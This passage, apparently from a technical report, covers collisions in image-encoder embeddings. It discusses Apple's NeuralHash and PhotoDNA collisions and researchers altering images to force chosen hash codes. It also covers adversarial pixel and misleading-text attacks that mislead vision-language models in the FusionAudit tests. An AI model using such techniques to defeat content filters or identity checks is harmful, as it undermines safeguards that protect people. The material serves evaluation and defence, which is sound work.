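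CLIP may still be a poor choice for this task, since the arrangement of buttons and fields matters and CLIP's pooled embedding did badly on object positions in What'sUp. A test would search for screens with known matches and count how often each encoder ranks a match near the top. Ayli and colleagues report a top-five accuracy of 92% for their system, which represents each screen as a network of buttons, tables and other elements, but give no such figure for CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2.

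## What collisions mean for trusting a deployed classifier

A company that buys a classifier usually learns how accurate it was on a set of labelled test examples. That accuracy figure reflects every wrong answer on the test, including those caused by collisions, but it doesn't cover kinds of input that the test lacks.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 pairs of images at random from those that an application receives, and no pair has the same representation. If a share p of all pairs collide, the probability of this result is

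(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

The probability of finding no collisions falls to 5% when the collision rate p is 0.000998, so the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of pairs collide. For n pairs without a collision, the upper limit on the collision rate at this confidence level is about 3/n.

This calculation does not depend on the number of pixels. Salman and colleagues call testing on datasets "inherently limited" because even the largest dataset covers the space of possible images very sparsely. Sparse coverage rules out conclusions that hold for every possible image, but it does not make the estimate of an average less precise.

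A limit of 0.1% may still be too high for the application. If one pair in 10,000 collided, a test of 3,000 pairs would find no collision 74% of the time. At that rate, a program that compares each new photograph with 20,000 stored ones would get two false matches per photograph on average.

A random sample also contains few rare inputs. If one scan in 30,000 shows a certain disease, 3,000 random scans have a 90% chance of including none. To show that the classifier misses fewer than 0.1% of these cases, the developer needs to test it on about 3,000 scans of patients with the disease and find no misses.

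The calculation also assumes randomly drawn inputs, so it gives no limit for inputs that someone has searched for, such as the photographs Salman and colleagues altered.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In 2021, Apple proposed to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photographs uploaded to iCloud. The plan relied on NeuralHash, a perceptual hash function, which is meant to give an image and its resized or cropped copies the same short code. A neural network turns the photograph into a vector, which a further step reduces to a 96-bit code. The system then checks only whether this code is on a list, so two photographs with the same code get the same result at this stage, whatever they show.

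Unrelated photographs can share a NeuralHash code by chance. Dwyer (2021), in *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions*, computed the codes of all 1.43 million images in ImageNet and found two such pairs. That is a rate of 2 in about 1.02 trillion pairs. Dwyer reports 2 in 2 trillion because he counts each pair in both orders. If NeuralHash spread its codes evenly over all 2⁹⁶ possibilities, the expected number of collisions would be about 10⁻¹⁷.

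Collisions are much more common among images of faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* found several NeuralHash collisions between visibly different faces after computing codes for only 65,536 images. Those images form about 2.1 billion pairs, so even two collisions would be a rate nearly 500 times that in ImageNet. A rate measured on general photographs can therefore greatly underestimate the rate in a collection of portraits.

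They also found the opposite fault, in which images that should have had the same code often did not. Whenever a vector space is divided into cells, two similar vectors can lie on opposite sides of a border.

Apple (2021) tested NeuralHash by comparing the codes of 100 million ordinary photographs with those of known illegal images, and found three false matches. A second test, on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults, found none. By the 3/n rule, the second result only puts an upper limit of about 6 in a million on the false match rate for such images, which is 200 times the rate measured in the larger test.

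Apple intended to act only on accounts with many matches. A phone would attach an encrypted record to each uploaded photograph, and Apple's servers could decrypt the records of matching photographs only after an account exceeded a threshold, initially about 30 matches. To choose the threshold, Apple assumed a false match rate of one in a million. It described this rate as two orders of magnitude above the measured rate, but it is only 33 times as high.

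If false matches are independent, a library is very unlikely to reach the threshold by accident. A library of 5 million photographs would have five false matches on average, and the probability of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion. But false matches may not be independent, because the hash is designed to give almost identical pictures the same code. Someone who takes 30 such pictures of one scene could get 30 false matches from one coincidence.

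The threshold also gives little protection against deliberate collisions. Soon after NeuralHash became available, researchers showed that they could alter a harmless image to give it a chosen code. An attacker could repeat this for 30 images, enough to reach the threshold, and send them to someone else.

Apple planned two further checks. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, the servers would first use a second, independent hash to compare low-resolution versions of the matching photographs with the known images. This was meant to reject pictures that someone had altered to match under NeuralHash. Human reviewers would then look at the remaining low-resolution versions before Apple disabled or reported an account.

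Both checks avoid the bottleneck because they use the picture rather than its first code. If one unrelated image in 1,000 also collided under the second hash, independently of the first, the second hash would remove 99.9% of the false matches. It would remove fewer if both hashes tended to confuse faces. A reviewer can recognise a harmless photograph even if both hashes match, but then a stranger looks at private pictures, and too many false matches could overwhelm the reviewers.

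*Mitigating the Collision of Apple's CSAM NeuralHash* (Dwyer, 2021) proposed CLIP as a second check because it could distinguish a real image from an artificial one made to have the same NeuralHash code. But anyone can download CLIP and try to match its vectors too. Apple's second hash would have run only on its servers, which makes a match harder to find, but Dwyer objected to a design whose security depends on keeping a model secret.

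Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices and that Apple has not disclosed what it is now for. Apple told them that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions. Their collisions are between pairs of faces, not between innocent photographs and Apple's list, so they do not directly refute Apple's estimate for whole accounts. However, they show that one false match rate may not fit every user's photographs.

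Collisions can also be found with longer codes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many companies use for the same purpose, produces 1,152-bit codes and counts two codes as a match if they are close enough. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found near collisions after between about 25,000 and 131,000 evaluations, depending on the threshold. The European Commission had put the false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by one of PhotoDNA's creators, who did not explain there how he obtained it.

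### Whether a system can recognise its own blind spots

A system could flag difficult inputs for review if it could identify them. But a confidence score computed from the representation is the same for both inputs in a colliding pair, so it can't show which one the system misclassifies.

If the training data included both the lizard and the racing car, training pushes the head's probabilities towards ½, so the score can mark both as doubtful. If the data included only the lizard, the head may give the racing car the same high confidence, because the two have the same vector.

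*Certified Interface Aliases* tested whether a score could help with ordinary questions, using the frozen verifier Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1,280 reasoning steps about images. For each step, a router (a rule that decides how to use further computing time) could accept the verifier's first judgement, prompt it to look at the image again, have it reason further, or encode a higher-resolution crop.

A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, produced the score by estimating from the image's representation alone whether the step was correct. The router used this estimate to predict which response would help most. The table shows the average change in the probability that the verifier assigned to the right judgement, compared with always accepting its first judgement.

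| Rule | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always look again | +0.002 | −0.008 to +0.010 |
| Always reason further | 0.000 | −0.007 to +0.008 |
| Always encode a crop | −0.021 | −0.035 to −0.008 |
| Choose by the score from the image | +0.001 | −0.007 to +0.009 |
| Choose by the verifier's confidence | −0.001 | −0.009 to +0.007 |
| Choose the best response with hindsight | +0.058 | +0.050 to +0.067 |

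The last row shows that the right response differed between items, so a perfect router would have improved the results. To check that their method could detect information in the representation, the researchers also trained it on a fact they knew was there. It ranked positive examples above negative ones 99.99% of the time, compared with 52% for random labels.

Another version of the rule, which acted on items on one side of a median score, did better, with gains of 0.015 to 0.021. The improvement came from how this version used earlier measurements to choose the response, not from the score, since replacing the score with a random number still produced a gain of 0.018.

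Part of the explanation may be a limit that the paper calls the fiber ceiling. Let g(a) be the gain from response a on an item, and let S be the signal that the router receives. The router must treat all items with the same signal alike, so its advantage over the best fixed response is at most

E[ maxₐ E[g(a) | S] ] − maxₐ E[g(a)],

where E is the average over items. Suppose two equally common pictures have the same representation, and a higher-resolution crop raises accuracy by 0.4 on one and lowers it by 0.4 on the other. Choosing separately for each picture would gain 0.2 on average. A router that receives only the representation must crop both or neither, so it gains nothing.

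A better router might have done more with the same information, so the experiment does not show that the ceiling was zero for the ordinary questions. Six routers trained directly on the measured gains changed accuracy by between −0.003 and +0.003. Six others used the verifier's internal state, which also depends on the question and the reasoning step. The best of these raised accuracy by 0.010, but the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the six tests.

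On the 80 colliding pairs, where further reasoning provably can't help, the router based on the image score selected further reasoning every time. It could not detect that the detail was missing.

### When several applications share an encoder

If three classifiers use the same encoder, none of them can distinguish two inputs that collide in it. Suppose a bank rejects a document when at least two of three classifiers call it forged, and each classifier errs on 5% of documents. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on about 0.7% of documents. But if the shared encoder makes all three fail together on 4% of documents, the majority vote is wrong on at least 4%, and adding more classifiers that fail on the same documents can't bring the error rate below that.

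The example assumes that the products use the output of the same stage of the encoder and need to tell the same inputs apart. Salman and colleagues do not measure how often different products fail together, and the MMVP results suggest that LLaVA only partly shares CLIP's weaknesses.

A more direct test would give the same images to several products and measure whether those that share an encoder fail on the same images more often than those that do not. Until a buyer has such figures, it is safer not to count two products with the same encoder as independent checks.

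### What each remedy changes

Since no head can separate an exact collision, a remedy has to change the representation or bring in other information.

A second encoder provides another representation, but every image then has to pass through two networks. Adding DINOv2 to LLaVA roughly tripled its score on the CLIP-blind pairs. A higher-resolution crop can also restore lost details if it shows the right part of the picture. In the routing experiment, cropping without regard to the question lowered accuracy by 0.021, while choosing the best of ten crops with hindsight raised it by 0.035.

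If the collision arises when the program shrinks the image, random resizing can avoid the whole-number ratios at which the known construction works. Switching to a different resizing method is less reliable. Researchers had reported that area averaging resists a related attack, in which a picture shows something else after shrinking, but *Certified Interface Aliases* points out that at whole-number ratios area averaging is the same as box resizing, which still allows exact collisions.

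#### Training the encoder to resist alterations

Robust CLIP, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues published in 2024, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on deliberately altered images without using labels. One way to do this is to keep the new encoder's vector for any slightly altered image close to the old encoder's vector for the original. If f is the old encoder and f′ the new one, training then minimises the largest value of

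‖f′(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

over all alterations δ up to a fixed size.

Suppose training keeps this distance below r for two photographs x and t. The triangle inequality then gives

‖f′(x + δ) − f′(t)‖ ≥ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖ − 2r.

If the old vectors were 1 apart and r is 0.2, no permitted change to x can bring its vector closer than 0.6 to t's. For vectors of length 1, this means a cosine similarity of at most 0.82, whereas Salman and colleagues typically reached 0.98. This training therefore makes matches like theirs harder to produce with small changes, provided it also works on images outside the training set.

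This fine-tuning does not remove existing collisions. If the old encoder gives two unaltered photographs the same vector, the loss pulls both new vectors towards that same point. The fine-tuned encoder also has fewer output dimensions than input dimensions, so the dimension argument still applies. If the permitted alterations are too large, the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits can arise here too.

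#### Closing the gap between images and texts

Another remedy is to narrow the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image vectors and text vectors, without changing the encoder. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) show in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* that moving the text vectors towards the image vectors can make a classifier's decisions steadier.

Take two labels with vectors x₁ and x₂, and let y be the image's vector measured from the point halfway between them. The image is nearer to the first label if

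(x₁ − x₂) · y > 0.

Random noise with standard deviation σ in each entry of the label vectors changes this number by an amount with standard deviation √2 σ‖y‖. The proof assumes that the noise leaves the halfway point in place. If both labels move towards the image in a direction at right angles to x₁ − x₂, the number stays the same but ‖y‖ shrinks, so the noise changes it less.

Suppose the number is 0.05 and σ is 0.025. When ‖y‖ = 1.2, the noise leaves the decision unchanged 88% of the time. After a shift that reduces ‖y‖ to 0.9, this rises to 94%.

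The benefit depends on the classifier choosing the nearest label by distance. A classifier that compares dot products doesn't benefit, because the shift adds the same amount to every label's score and doesn't change the effect of the noise.

Chowers and colleagues tested several pretrained models and found that closing the gap made decisions steadier when they added random noise or rounded the vectors, without changing accuracy in the absence of noise. Closing the gap also raised accuracy when they reworded the possible answers to questions about pictures, although rewording does not satisfy the proof's assumptions. This is useful because changing the caption template can lower such models' accuracy by more than 6%.

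The shift takes little compute because it requires no training. But the gap is not exactly at right angles to the differences between texts, so sometimes only a small shift is safe, and a larger one can reduce accuracy somewhat. The experiments tested noise and rewording, not images altered by a deliberate search. If two images have the same vector, they are still the same distance from any given label after the shift, so closing the gap does not help the classifier tell them apart.

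### Testing all the routes into a model

Many of the experiments above examine the output of a separate image encoder. Some newer vision-language models feed image information into several layers of the language model, and others process images and text in the same layers from the start. In these models, two images whose representations match at one stage may still differ in the information they give the language model.

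In *FusionAudit*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 18 openly available vision-language models on 1,500 questions about charts, documents and pictures. They altered the images in two ways, by changing pixels slightly and by adding misleading text. The table shows the share of each model's originally correct answers that became wrong after the images were altered, averaged over the models in each group.

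| How the image enters the language model | Models | Pixel test aimed at the encoder | Three standard tests combined | With two stronger tests added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a connector to a separately trained model | 4 | 45.2% | 86.4% | 97.0% |
| Through a connector, with extensive joint training | 7 | 40.7% | 71.5% | 88.4% |
| At several layers, or in shared layers from the start | 7 | 16.5% | 50.5% | 75.6% |

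The encoder test pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value, yet most answers stayed correct. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that changing the embedding determines what every application does. It also means a developer who tests only the encoder may greatly underestimate how easily someone can mislead the whole system, especially with the newer designs.

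Rankings also depended on the choice of tests. When the researchers replaced one common pixel test with the full audit, 8 of the 18 models moved by at least three places. Gemma3-12B fell from second to seventh.

Adding a test can only raise the combined failure rate, so some increase in the last column was inevitable. The increases were 10.6, 16.9 and 25.1 percentage points for the three groups, and their size matters because a buyer who relied on the standard tests would have missed these failures. The final failure rates are lower bounds, since other alterations might cause failures where these did not.

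The newer designs had lower failure rates, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the groups also differ in training data and size. The models also answered different numbers of questions correctly at the start, so the percentages are not all based on the same questions. The pixel tests required full access to each model, which an outsider may not have.

### Critical applications

Salman and colleagues conclude that pretrained models of this kind "should not be used for critical applications" until researchers address the limitations of the models' embeddings. They argue that good benchmark results come from a small sample of possible inputs and can't predict how a model behaves on other inputs.

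Testing on the task itself addresses this well when nobody has a reason to deceive the system. A hospital can test a classifier on its own scans, check each important disease separately and repeat the test when it buys a new scanner. Any mistakes that collisions cause on these scans count towards the measured error rate. The hospital can then compare that rate with its doctors' error rate, which matters more for patients than whether two very different images share a vector. Banning classifiers just because collisions exist would exclude every image encoder that compresses its input enough.

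The advice is much stronger when someone benefits from a wrong answer, as in identity checks or filters for illegal content. An attacker can prepare an image in advance, as Salman and colleagues did against ImageBind's own classifier, and a low error rate on ordinary images does not limit how often such attacks succeed. The operator needs people to try to defeat the whole system, and a check that does not depend on the same encoder.

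Random testing also becomes impractical when even very rare mistakes are unacceptable. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier errs on fewer than one input in a million, a developer needs about 3 million correctly labelled test inputs and no errors on any of them. Few organisations can collect that many for a critical task, so most have to limit the harm a single wrong decision can do, for example by requiring a person to confirm it.
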